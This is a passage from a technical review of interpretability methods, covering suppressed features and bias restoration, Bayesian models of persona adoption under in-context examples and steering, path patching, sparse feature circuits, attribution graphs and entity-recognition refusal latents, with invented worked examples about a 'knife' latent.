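| Intervention | AUROC for B | Error when B is present | Error when B is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (suppressed) | 0.505 | 0.397 | 0.000 |
| Absolute value | 0.159 | 0.229 | 0.912 |
| Old bias | 0.815 | 0.223 | 0.001 |

On inputs that contain B, the two interventions reduce the error by almost the same amount. The absolute value's failure is visible only on inputs without B. B's output was usually higher on these inputs than on those with B, so the absolute value's AUROC is far below 0.5.

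Restoring the bias only partly worked. The researchers used separate inputs to set a detection threshold that about 1% of inputs without B would exceed. At that threshold, the restored output detected 35.5% of the inputs with B. AUROC after restoring the bias stayed between 0.810 and 0.817 across all 15 angles they tested, so A and B did not need to point in opposite directions.

### Why a bias cannot change the ranking

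Let s be the part of B's pre-activation that depends on the input. The output is ReLU(s + b). If s is higher for one input than for another, adding the same b to both leaves it higher, whatever b is. The ReLU can turn both sums into zero and create a tie, but it can't reverse their order. For any detection threshold τ of at least 0,

ReLU(s + b) > τ exactly when s > τ − b

so changing the bias only moves the point at which s counts as high enough.

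In an invented example, two inputs with B have s equal to −0.2 and −0.5, and two without B have s equal to −0.4 and −0.9. If b is 0, all four outputs are zero, and AUROC is 0.5 because it counts a tie as half. Raising b to 1 gives outputs of 0.8 and 0.5 with B, and 0.6 and 0.1 without it. Of the four possible pairs of one input with B and one without, three now have a higher output for the input with B, so AUROC is 0.75. The remaining pair, 0.5 against 0.6, is in the wrong order, and no bias can correct it. Perfect detection is possible only if every input with B has a higher s than every input without it.

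Other properties are the main source of such errors. Restoring the bias gave an AUROC of 0.946 when inputs with B alone were compared with inputs with A alone, but 0.840 when other properties were also present. Some errors are unavoidable because A and B affect the hidden numbers only through the difference x_B − x_A. For example, an input with A at 0.3 and no B has the same difference, −0.3, as one with A at 0.6 and B at 0.3, so no function of the four hidden numbers can give the right answer for both.

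The old bias adds the same amount to every input, so by itself it carries no information about B. It still made the output selective because the information was already in s. A contextual cue could work in the same way. Suppose any hint at an object raises the knife latent's pre-activation by 0.5. The latent might then fire in kitchen scenes, where it was just below its threshold, but stay inactive in a text about tax law, where it was far below. Its activity would be specific to kitchens even though a hint at any object would cause the same increase. Testing on tax law would not reveal this, but testing a cue unrelated to knives in the same kitchen scene would.

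### Networks where the bias helps less

The researchers repeated the test with other kinds of network. This table gives the average AUROC for B over 30 networks of each kind, all with a fixed first encoder during suppression:

| Network | Before suppression | Suppressed | Old bias restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, as above | 0.853 | 0.504 | 0.820 |
| GELU instead of ReLU | 0.853 | 0.851 | 0.851 |
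| ReLU with an extra layer | 0.787 | 0.509 | 0.538 |
| ReLU, encoder learned before suppression | 0.795 | 0.540 | 0.658 |

GELU is a smooth function that gives small negative outputs for negative inputs instead of cutting them off at zero. Suppression reduced the typical size of B's output from 0.136 to 0.007 but hardly changed how its values ranked, so comparing them could still detect B about as well as before. Restoring the bias made the values larger without improving detection, because no threshold had cut them off.

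The extra layer could change during suppression, so the old bias no longer suited the values reaching the final output. Restoring the output's old weights along with its bias raised AUROC to 0.688, still well below 0.787. In the last row of the table, the networks learned their own encoder instead of receiving one with A and B in opposite directions. Restoring the bias in these networks recovered some of the lost detection, but much less than in the main experiment.

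Restoring the bias did not recover B when the encoder could also change during suppression. With the encoder learning as fast as the rest of the network, the length of B's direction in the encoder fell from 0.2 to 0.0023. Restoring the bias then gave an AUROC of 0.501, about chance, and the score of a linear probe on the hidden activations fell from 0.867 to 0.511.

It would be natural to blame the penalty on B's output for this loss, but the researchers found another cause. They started from suppressed networks, unfroze the encoder and trained only the other 15 outputs. B's direction still shrank, to 0.0025. When they removed B from the inputs and trained the same 15 outputs, its length stayed at 0.2. Since B was independent of the other properties, it only added noise to their outputs, so training reduced it. For a simplified case in which the effect of B on the other outputs is fixed,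 they show that their error is

L(v) = L(0) + (σ²/n)·vᵀHv

where v is B's direction in the encoder, σ² is the variance of B's strength, n is the number of outputs, and H describes how strongly the other outputs respond to changes in the hidden numbers. The error grows with the square of v's length, except in directions that don't affect the other outputs. In a language model, concepts are rarely independent. Knowing about knives helps to predict words about food, so training on cooking texts might preserve a suppressed knife feature.

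Even then, some trace of B remained. A more flexible probe, built from decision trees, still reached an AUROC of 0.722 after the encoder had adapted, compared with 0.931 before suppression. Adding noise equal to 10% of the original size of the hidden activations lowered this to 0.502, about chance level. The failure of bias restoration and a linear probe therefore does not prove that B was deleted, although a trace this fragile may be of little use to the network.

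Samanta and colleagues also changed the bias on one token's logit in a small transformer, and the token's average probability rose from 0.0031 to 0.0035. They don't claim that this restored a feature. If the bias raises the logit by Δ, the probability p becomes

p' = e^Δ·p / (1 + (e^Δ − 1)·p)

which is higher than p for every positive Δ, whatever the input. Raising the logit for "knife" would likewise make the word more likely in a text about tax law.

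These experiments show that suppression can leave a feature behind a threshold, but not that it usually does in language models. The inputs were artificial, and restoring the feature required a bias saved from before suppression. Someone studying a cue has no such saved value, and the cue may change much more than one bias.

### When behaviour changes suddenly

A model's behaviour can also seem to switch on at a certain point. If a persona appears only after the twentieth hint, that hint may have added no more than any of the others, even if it looks like the trigger.

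Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested this with five personas, including a psychopathic one and one that believes life has no meaning. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say a given statement, and measured the probability of the persona's answer. They placed up to 128 other questions of the same type before this one, each with the persona's answer. They also steered the model along the difference between its average activations for answers that matched the persona and for answers that didn't.

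Their formula for the result is

log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The log odds are log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the persona's answer, so p is 0.5 when they are zero. N is the number of examples, and m is the strength of the steering. The other four values come from fitting the formula to the model's answers:

- b is the log odds without examples or steering, which are negative for a persona that the model rarely adopts.
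- a is how much one unit of steering adds.
- γ is how much weight the examples have.
- α is how quickly later examples lose value.

The formula comes from Bayes' rule, in which the log odds after seeing some evidence equal the log odds before it plus a term for the evidence. Bigelow and colleagues treat the persona and its absence as the two hypotheses. Every example fits the persona, so if all examples counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to N. Earlier work found diminishing returns, so Bigelow and colleagues assume that the nth example adds an amount proportional to n^(−α), and the total therefore grows roughly as N^(1−α). With α = 0.5, the hundredth example adds a tenth as much as the first.

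The steering term rests on the assumption that the persona corresponds to a direction and that the log odds rise linearly as the activation moves along it. Steering then adds the same amount to the log odds in every context.

The persona's answer becomes the more likely one when the log odds pass zero. Solving for N gives the crossover point:

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

Suppose a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering, N* is 6², or 36 examples. With m = 1, the numerator falls from 6 to 4 and N* to 16. With m = −1, it rises to 64. The unsteered model would change as follows:

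| Examples | Log odds | Probability of the persona's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 9 | −3 | 4.7% |
| 25 | −1 | 26.9% |
| 36 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 49 | 1 | 73.1% |
| 81 | 3 | 95.3% |

The first nine examples add 3 to the log odds, but the probability stays below 5%. From the 25th example to the 49th, the log odds rise by only 2, but the probability rises by 46 percentage points. The evidence therefore builds up fastest while the behaviour hardly changes. Someone who recorded only the more likely answer would see no change for 35 examples and then a sudden switch to the persona. The abrupt rises in conditional misalignment could have a similar cause, although each point on those curves comes from separately trained models.

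The same steering can also change the probability of an answer by a lot or a little, depending on the starting point. In this case, steering with m = 0.5 adds 1 to the log odds. After 30 examples, this raises the probability of the persona's answer from 37% to 62%, making it the more likely answer. With no examples, it raises the probability from 0.2% to 0.7%. A cue that seems to work only in a certain context may therefore have the same effect on the log odds in every context. To claim that the context makes the cue stronger, a researcher has to compare the cue's effects on the log odds across contexts.

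### How well the formula fits

To test the formula, Bigelow and colleagues left out up to three neighbouring steering strengths at a time, fitted the four values to the rest and predicted the probabilities for the missing strengths. The correlation with the model's actual probabilities averaged 0.98 across the five personas. For the predicted crossover points, it was 0.97. These are their results for other models:

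| Model | Correlation for probabilities | Correlation for crossover points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.98 | not given |

They also taught Llama-3.1-8B to swap the labels when classifying the sentiment of financial news. The correlation was 0.96 for this task and 0.87 for traits the model already tended to show.

The fit is impressive for a formula with four adjustable values, but the test was fairly easy. The missing strengths were mostly between or next to strengths used for fitting, and the formula was never tested on a new persona. Many probabilities were also close to 0 or 1, and predicting which one each was close to is enough to produce a high correlation. The results for crossover points are more informative because they cover the part of the curve where the answer changes.

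The formula also failed for strong steering. Beyond a certain strength, which varied between personas, the probability of the persona's answer moved towards 50% even after many examples. Some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct, did not clearly respond to steering.

Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages over 100 different sets of examples. If the model switched abruptly with every set, but after 20 examples with one set and after 50 with another, the average would still rise smoothly. So the results show that a smooth sum can explain the average curve, but not that the model changes smoothly in a single conversation. To test that, a researcher would have to add examples to one conversation and look for a jump in the log odds.

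### What the formula leaves open

Bigelow and colleagues describe the log odds as the model's belief in a persona, but they infer this belief from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The formula would fit equally well whether each example raised the pre-activation of one persona latent or hundreds of components each added a little to the answer's logit. The latent might also switch on at the first example, with later layers suppressing its effect until there was more evidence.

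One result from Bigelow and colleagues suggests that examples and steering may not act on the same direction. When they recomputed the steering direction from prompts that already contained examples, it changed sharply after a single example, and the new directions worked less well than the original when scaled to the same length. They call this counter-intuitive and have no explanation for it. Steering also worked in only one or a few layers of each model, and they leave open whether those layers hold the accumulated evidence or are just where the answer is easiest to change. Recording the pre-activations of persona latents after each added example would show whether any latent's pre-activation follows the same curve as the log odds.

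## How can activation through a specific pathway be shown?

A latent fires whenever its pre-activation crosses a threshold, so the firing alone doesn't show what caused it. To claim that a cue reactivated a feature through a specific pathway, a researcher has to find out which upstream components raised the pre-activation and whether they respond to that cue in particular.

A specific pathway and an unspecific push can also activate a latent together. Suppose the knife latent has a threshold of 2 and a pre-activation of 0.8 in a kitchen scene, and "diced the onions" raises it to 2.4. Components that react to any new activity supply 0.7 of the increase, and components that react to cutting supply 0.9. The unspecific part alone would raise the latent to 1.5 and the specific part alone to 1.7, both below the threshold, so the latent fires only because it receives both.

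A specific pathway's contribution can also be small. If the latent starts at 1.9 and a head that responds to cutting adds 0.2, the pathway drives the activation, although its effect would be hard to distinguish from that of a paraphrase.

### Following one connection at a time

Patching a head's output affects every later component that reads it. Path patching limits the change to a chosen route. Kevin Wang and others introduced it in 2022, and used it to identify 26 attention heads that explain how GPT-2 small picks the right name in the John and Mary task. For the knife latent, the simplest version has four steps:

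1. Run the model on the scene with the cue (the source run) and without it (the target run), and store the output of every component.
2. Run the target prompt again, but give one head its output from the source run.
3. Hold every other component before the knife latent at its output from the target run.
4. Read the knife latent's pre-activation.

Any change must have come straight from that head. If the autoencoder reads the residual stream, the researcher can even calculate the change without another run. The pre-activation is w · x + b, and x is the sum of the components' outputs, so

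direct effect = w · (output_source − output_target)

If w · output is −3 for this head in the target run and 0.5 in the source run, the head accounts for 3.5 of the increase. To test a longer route, such as from the head through an MLP to the latent, the researcher changes only the copy of the head's output that the MLP receives, then passes the MLP's new output to the latent.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. One of their examples is a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to its input:

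G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path to the output. They give each appearance its own label:

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

Suppose a researcher believes that the path through both layers doesn't matter. Replacing x₃ with the input from another prompt, and leaving the other three alone, should then have no effect on the output. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore patch the paths that a hypothesis leaves out, and score the hypothesis by how little changes:

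proportion explained = 1 − (change from patching the omitted paths) / (change from patching all paths)

Say the cue raises the knife latent's pre-activation by 4, and a researcher thinks two heads carry the whole effect. If feeding the neutral prompt into all the other paths lowers the pre-activation by 1, the two heads account for 75% of the effect.

### A familiar explanation that covered 28%

Such scores can be disappointing. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the standard explanation of induction in a two-layer transformer without MLPs, using ordinary web text. Induction is the behaviour in which a model is given "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N" and continues with "athan". In the standard explanation, an early head marks each token with the one before it, and a later head uses these marks to find what followed the previous "N".

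The paths in the standard explanation accounted for only 28.2% of what the later heads contributed. Adding paths that carry the same tokens through other early heads raised this to 48.6%, and letting the heads match up to three tokens raised it to 55.2%. The team then found that one of the later heads also repeats earlier words without any match, so that once "Newport" has appeared in a text, the head makes it more likely to appear again. Adding the paths for this behaviour brought the total to 73.5%. A researcher who finds a plausible route from "diced" to the knife latent should therefore report how much of the increase that route explains.

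The choice of neutral prompt also matters here. GPT-2 small usually continues "The organization estimates that 40-" with another number. Across such prompts, the probability of a number was 88.1%. It fell to 82.5% when noise was added to the input of one head, but stayed at 88.0% when that head was given a different number. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest that the head helps the model recognise that the last item was a number, which is still true after the number is swapped. Similarly, comparing "diced the onions" with "tasted the onions" can't reveal heads that recognise cooking, because both phrases involve it, although those heads may keep the knife latent close to its threshold.

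An explanation can score 100% and still be incomplete. If five identical heads determine the output by majority vote, any three of them are enough to reproduce it, so leaving out the other two doesn't lower the score.

### Sparse feature circuits

A path between two heads carries many features at once. Marks and colleagues trace connections between latents instead. They train autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer, estimate how much each latent and each reconstruction error affects a chosen metric, and keep those whose effect is above a cut-off. They use the same method to estimate the effects of the connections between the ones they kept. The result is a sparse feature circuit, a graph that runs from the input to the metric.

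For a silent knife latent, the metric should be its pre-activation, since the latent's own value has a gradient of zero below the threshold.

To check a circuit, Marks and colleagues replace everything outside it with its average value and compute

faithfulness = (circuit − empty) / (full − empty)

where "full" is the metric in the intact model, "circuit" is the metric with only the circuit intact, and "empty" is the metric with everything set to its average. If these are 5, 4 and 1, faithfulness is 3/4. They also do the reverse, averaging the circuit and leaving the rest intact. A score near 0 then means that the circuit has left out little.

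They tested this on subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. Fewer than 100 latents and error terms explained most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 individual neurons were needed to explain half. The comparison somewhat favors the latents, since one error term can carry far more information than one neuron. But setting only a few of the circuit's latents to their average values was enough to remove the model's ability, even with all the error terms in place.

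One of the circuits has two routes. After "The athlete that the managers like", the next verb has to agree with "athlete", not "managers". Some latents detect the subject's number and directly promote matching verbs. Others detect where the clause begins and ends, and help carry the subject's number to the end of the clause. But to get a circuit small enough to read, the team had to raise the cut-off until only 86 latents and error terms remained, with a faithfulness of 0.21. A pathway that a person can follow may therefore be only a small part of the explanation.

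Marks and colleagues also leave out the first two layers when they measure faithfulness, because latents there often respond to particular words that don't recur in new sentences. This suggests comparing cues that use different words for the same idea. If "diced the onions" and "carved the roast" activate different early latents but share the later route to the knife latent, the route probably responds to cutting rather than to a particular verb. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* applies an adapted version of the method to tasks that a model learns from examples in its prompt, where the relevant cue is spread over several lines.

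### Attribution graphs

An MLP between two latents makes the connection nonlinear, so the effect of one latent on another depends on what else is active. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) avoids this by replacing the MLPs with a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing its own input. In the paper's cross-layer version, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

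To explain one output on one prompt, they add back whatever the transcoder failed to predict, so that the replacement gives the same output as the original model. They also freeze two things at their values from the ordinary run: the attention patterns, which determine how much each position reads from the others, and the divisors that normalise activations. Each latent's pre-activation is then a plain sum of contributions from upstream:

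contribution = a · w

Here a is the upstream latent's activation and w is the strength of its connection on this prompt. Each contribution is an arrow in the attribution graph. Separating the contributions lets us distinguish a pre-activation of zero made of +3 and −3 from one with no inputs.

The full graph can have millions of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues prune it to the latents that most affect the output. This typically removes about nine in ten latents, but the pruned graph explains a fifth less of the behaviour. They then change some of the remaining latents in the original model and check that the effects match the graph.

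These checks were moderately encouraging. One latent's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first latent. When the team disturbed the replacement model and the original in the same way, the resulting changes one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The two models diverged more over further layers, so a short route in a graph is more trustworthy than a long one. The cross-layer design can also make a route look shorter than it is. In one case, latents for Copenhagen and Denmark seemed to reinforce each other over several layers, and the graph merged the repeated Copenhagen steps into one.

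### What an attribution graph leaves out

The frozen attention patterns are a serious problem for comparing two prompts. Suppose an upstream latent contributes a₁w₁ in the neutral run and a₂w₂ in the run with the cue. The difference is

a₂w₂ − a₁w₁ = (a₂ − a₁)w₁ + a₂(w₂ − w₁)

Suppose a "cooking" latent has an activation of 2 in both runs, but the cue makes a head attend more to its position, raising w from 0.5 to 1.25. The latent's contribution then rises from 1 to 2.5 entirely because of the change in attention. The two graphs show both contributions, but not what made the head attend more to that position. Ameisen and colleagues found the same gap when Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter in front of 1945, but not to anything that identified 1945 as the right year.

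Reconstruction errors can also prevent researchers from tracing a pathway further back. When the team scrambled the capitals and spelling of a request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, which have no inputs in the graph, so the team couldn't trace what had activated the latents for refusal.

The most relevant gap here is that the graphs normally contain only active latents, so the knife latent is missing from the graph of the neutral prompt. If the cue works by switching off an inhibitor, the inhibitor is missing from the graph of the cue prompt, even though its absence is what needs explaining. Ameisen and colleagues can add a silent latent by hand, but they first need to know which of millions to add. Their solution is to compare pairs of prompts and look at latents active on at least one of them. They also suggest looking for silent latents that switch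 on when another latent is ablated. Some of these will just be near their thresholds, so that search needs the margins too.

Later tools have made the method easier to use, but these gaps remain. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a library for models with public weights. It traces effects from every non-zero latent and lets users set latents to any value to check the result. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organisations, have since published replications and extensions.

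*Weight Patching* (2026) describes a different extension, suited to features that training has suppressed. It compares a base model with a fine-tuned version and tests heads and individual neurons through the weights that differ. The aim is to separate the components where a behaviour originates from those that gather its effects or carry it out, which denoising alone can't do.

### How a known name holds back "can't answer"

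The clearest natural example of inhibition and release is how a model handles names. It should answer questions about Michael Jordan but say that it doesn't know who Michael Batkin, an invented person, is. By comparing such prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku where latents for known names, or for questions with known answers, suppress "can't answer" latents.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a question in a chat adds 4 to a "can't answer" latent by default, and that a known name adds −5. The total is −1 for Jordan, a known name, so the latent is inactive, and 4 for Batkin, an unknown name, so it fires. The latent can fire for Batkin simply because the −5 is missing, so a researcher who looked only for positive contributions from the name would find none.

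*Do I Know This Entity?* reports interventions on similar latents in Gemma 2. Ferrando and colleagues collected basketball players, films, cities and songs, and asked the model for facts about each. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For each latent, they calculated

separation = (share of unknown names on which it fires) − (share of known names on which it fires)

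and chose the latent whose lowest score across the four types was highest. This favours a latent for unfamiliarity in general over one for obscure films. The chosen latent in Gemma 2 2B fires on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", while its counterpart for known names fires on "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". Latents that separate the two groups well were most common from around layer 9.

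The team then steered the chat version of the model on questions about unknown names, 100 for each type. With the "unknown" latent increased, the model refused to answer almost 100% of the time for all four types. Increasing the "known" latent slightly reduced refusals, and in one case the model made up a birth date for a player who doesn't exist. As controls, the team used ten random latents at the same layer and strength. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

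The steering strength was between 400 and 550, about twice the length of the residual stream vector, so these results show what the directions can do under a very strong push. Another test avoids that problem. If d is the direction of the "unknown" latent, scaled to length 1, and W is a matrix that writes to the residual stream, the new matrix is

W_new = W − W d dᵀ

After this change to every such matrix, no component can write along d. The model then refused much less often, which is better evidence that its ordinary refusals depend on this direction.

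### Two routes from recognition to refusal

The two findings may not describe the same route, because the latents in Gemma also affect attention. Ferrando and colleagues found that two heads that fetch facts about a name attend more to known names, and that steering with the "unknown" latent reduces this attention even when the name is known. An attribution graph with frozen attention couldn't show this effect. Repeating the steering experiment with the attention patterns held fixed would help to separate the two routes, because any refusals that remained couldn't depend on changes in attention.

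Blocking a single latent may not be enough either. The forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* used transcoders on the same model and found that shared latents for entities were spread from layer 4 to layer 10, with the most at layer 10.

A latent that detects the right condition may still have the wrong effect on the output. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction that perfectly separates fake names from real ones but pushes the output away from refusal and towards invented facts. When asked for the capital of "Norlandia", the model began its answer with "Nor" with about 99% probability. Across the fake names, the part of the activation outside the detection direction was typically 12 times as large as the part along it. This larger part was mostly a copy of the name, and it decided the answer even though the detection signal was present. Showing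 that activation works through a specific pathway therefore requires evidence for each link, including the one from the latent to the output.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) may contain another case of release. It describes "gate" latents that fire before emphatic uses of "no". When the researchers inject a concept into the model's activations, these latents fire less and the model's answers become more assertive. The link to introspection is the researchers' hypothesis, and an injected concept is much less natural than a contextual cue.

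### Latents that fire together

If a pathway runs through many latents, blocking one at a time may understate its effect. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025; ACL 2026) group latents automatically. They ran short prompts through Gemma 2 2B and kept any latent that was among the five most active at some token. They linked pairs of latents in neighbouring layers whose activations across the prompt had a correlation above 0.9, then removed latents that fire on more than 1% of ordinary text. The remaining connected groups often matched a concept, such as China, or a relation, such as "capital city of".

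To test a group, they set its latents to zero and raised those of another group. On a question about China's language, replacing the China group with the Nigeria group should produce "English". This table shows how often the model gave the intended new answer:

| Groups changed | Country facts | Translation | Verb forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| Relation | 93% | 98% | 23% |
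| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

For country facts, using only the most influential latent for each concept or relation gave 83%, 83% and 75%. A single latent therefore produced most of the effect, but the group did clearly better. The groups for countries were also fairly specific, since removing them left accuracy at 93% on translation and 100% on verb forms. But removing the groups for verb forms lowered accuracy to between 63% and 73% on all three tasks.

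These results support intervening on groups, but correlations within a group aren't evidence of a pathway. If two latents each fire on the word "China" and nowhere else in the prompt, their correlation is exactly 1, whether one drives the other or both respond to the word separately. The method also can't find inhibition, because a latent that always prevents another from firing will never fire alongside it, and the two will never have a correlation near 1. The researchers also chose the final groups partly by hand. For a knife pathway, co-activation could suggest which latents to block together, but path patching would then be needed to show that they influence one another.

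### What each explanation predicts

The table below combines the methods above into five tests for activation through a specific pathway. It is not an established protocol, and none of the studies discussed here runs all five tests on one latent.

| Test | Prediction for an unspecific push | Prediction for a specific pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated cues of equal size | They raise the pre-activation about as much | They raise it much less |
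| Other latents with the same margin | They switch on about as often | Most stay silent, except related ones |
| Blocking the named upstream components | It removes no more of the increase than blocking a matched random set | It removes most of the increase, and the random set removes little |
| Copying only those components into the neutral run | It adds no more than copying a matched random set | It restores most of the increase |
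| Additive or interacting effects | The contributions mostly add up | They may add up, or one may depend on another |

"Equal size" means that, in the same scene, the unrelated cue changes the residual stream by a vector of about the same length. The other latents should have the same margin and similar sensitivity to paraphrases.

Blocking a pathway means giving the named components their outputs from the neutral run. Setting their outputs to zero instead can mismeasure the pathway's effect if the cue works by release. Suppose a head contributes −4 to the knife latent in the neutral run and −0.5 with the cue. Restoring the −4 lowers the pre-activation by 3.5, which correctly measures the release. Setting the head's output to zero raises the pre-activation by 0.5, as if the head had not contributed to the reactivation.

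The random set should contain the same number of heads and latents as the named set, from the same layers, and their outputs should change about as much between the two runs. Components whose outputs hardly change would make a weak control, since swapping them does almost nothing. As with latents, the researcher should choose the named components using one set of cues and test them on another.

For the last test, blocking and copying already supply the necessary numbers:

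interaction = p(cue) − p(named only) − p(rest only) + p(neutral)

Each p is a pre-activation. "Named only" is the neutral run with the named components copied in, and "rest only" is the cue run with them blocked. If the contributions add up, the interaction is 0. Additive effects fit both explanations, so this test can support a pathway but can give little evidence against one. A large interaction suggests that some component combines two pieces of information, such as an act of cutting and a kitchen. A small interaction could come from normalisation, which rescales the whole activation when anything is added to it.

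### Three cues for one latent

Here is an invented data set for the knife latent, again with a threshold of 2. The named components are two heads and a "cutting food" latent. Each cue has its own scene and neutral sentence. All values are pre-activations, except in the last row:

| Measurement | "diced the onions" | "opened the drawer" | "peeled the carrots" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentence | −1.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
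| Cue | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Unrelated cue of equal size | −0.6 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Cue, named components blocked | −0.2 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Cue, random set blocked | 2.8 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Neutral, named components copied in | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Neutral, random set copied in | −0.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Other latents with the same margin that switch on | 1% | 61% | 46% |

For the onions, the evidence favours a specific pathway. The cue adds 4.0. Blocking the named components removes 3.2 of this and copying them restores 3.1, while the random set accounts for only 0.2. An unrelated cue leaves the latent far below its threshold. The interaction is 3.0 − 2.1 + 0.2 − 1.0 = 0.1, so the contributions are nearly additive, which does not make the pathway less specific.

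The drawer result looks like a threshold effect, although a researcher might well have expected a pathway because drawers often contain knives. An unrelated cue adds the same 0.4, the named components do no better than random ones, and most other latents this close to their thresholds also switch on.

The result for carrots is ambiguous. The named components supply 0.8 or 0.9 of the increase of 1.6, far more than the random set, but an unrelated cue adds 0.7, which is enough to make the latent fire. The latent still fires, at 2.1, when the named components are blocked, and it also fires, at 2.2, when only those components are copied into the neutral run. A researcher who recorded only whether the latent fired could conclude from the blocking test that the pathway was irrelevant, and from the copying test that it fully explained the activation.

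This is an OR circuit in terms of whether the latent fires, even though the contributions to its pre-activation are almost additive. In the example at the start of this section, nearly the same two contributions formed an AND circuit because the latent started at 0.8 instead of 1.4. So whether a pathway seems necessary can depend on how close the scene has already brought the latent to its threshold.

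The result for the carrots would also vary with the wording. If paraphrases typically move the margin by 0.4, a latent at 2.1 would fire on about 60% of them. Whether the pathway reactivated the feature would then depend on the paraphrase, but the researcher could still report that the named components supplied roughly half of the increase.

The result is also ambiguous if a cue raises the pre-activation from 1.4 to 3.0, and blocking and copying the named components each give 1.6. Blocking removes nearly the whole increase, but copying restores almost none of it, and the interaction is 1.2. The named components are necessary here, but they have little effect without other activity that the researcher hasn't identified. That activity might come from another part of the knife pathway, or it might occur with any cue. Copying the named components into runs with various unrelated cues would help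 distinguish these possibilities.
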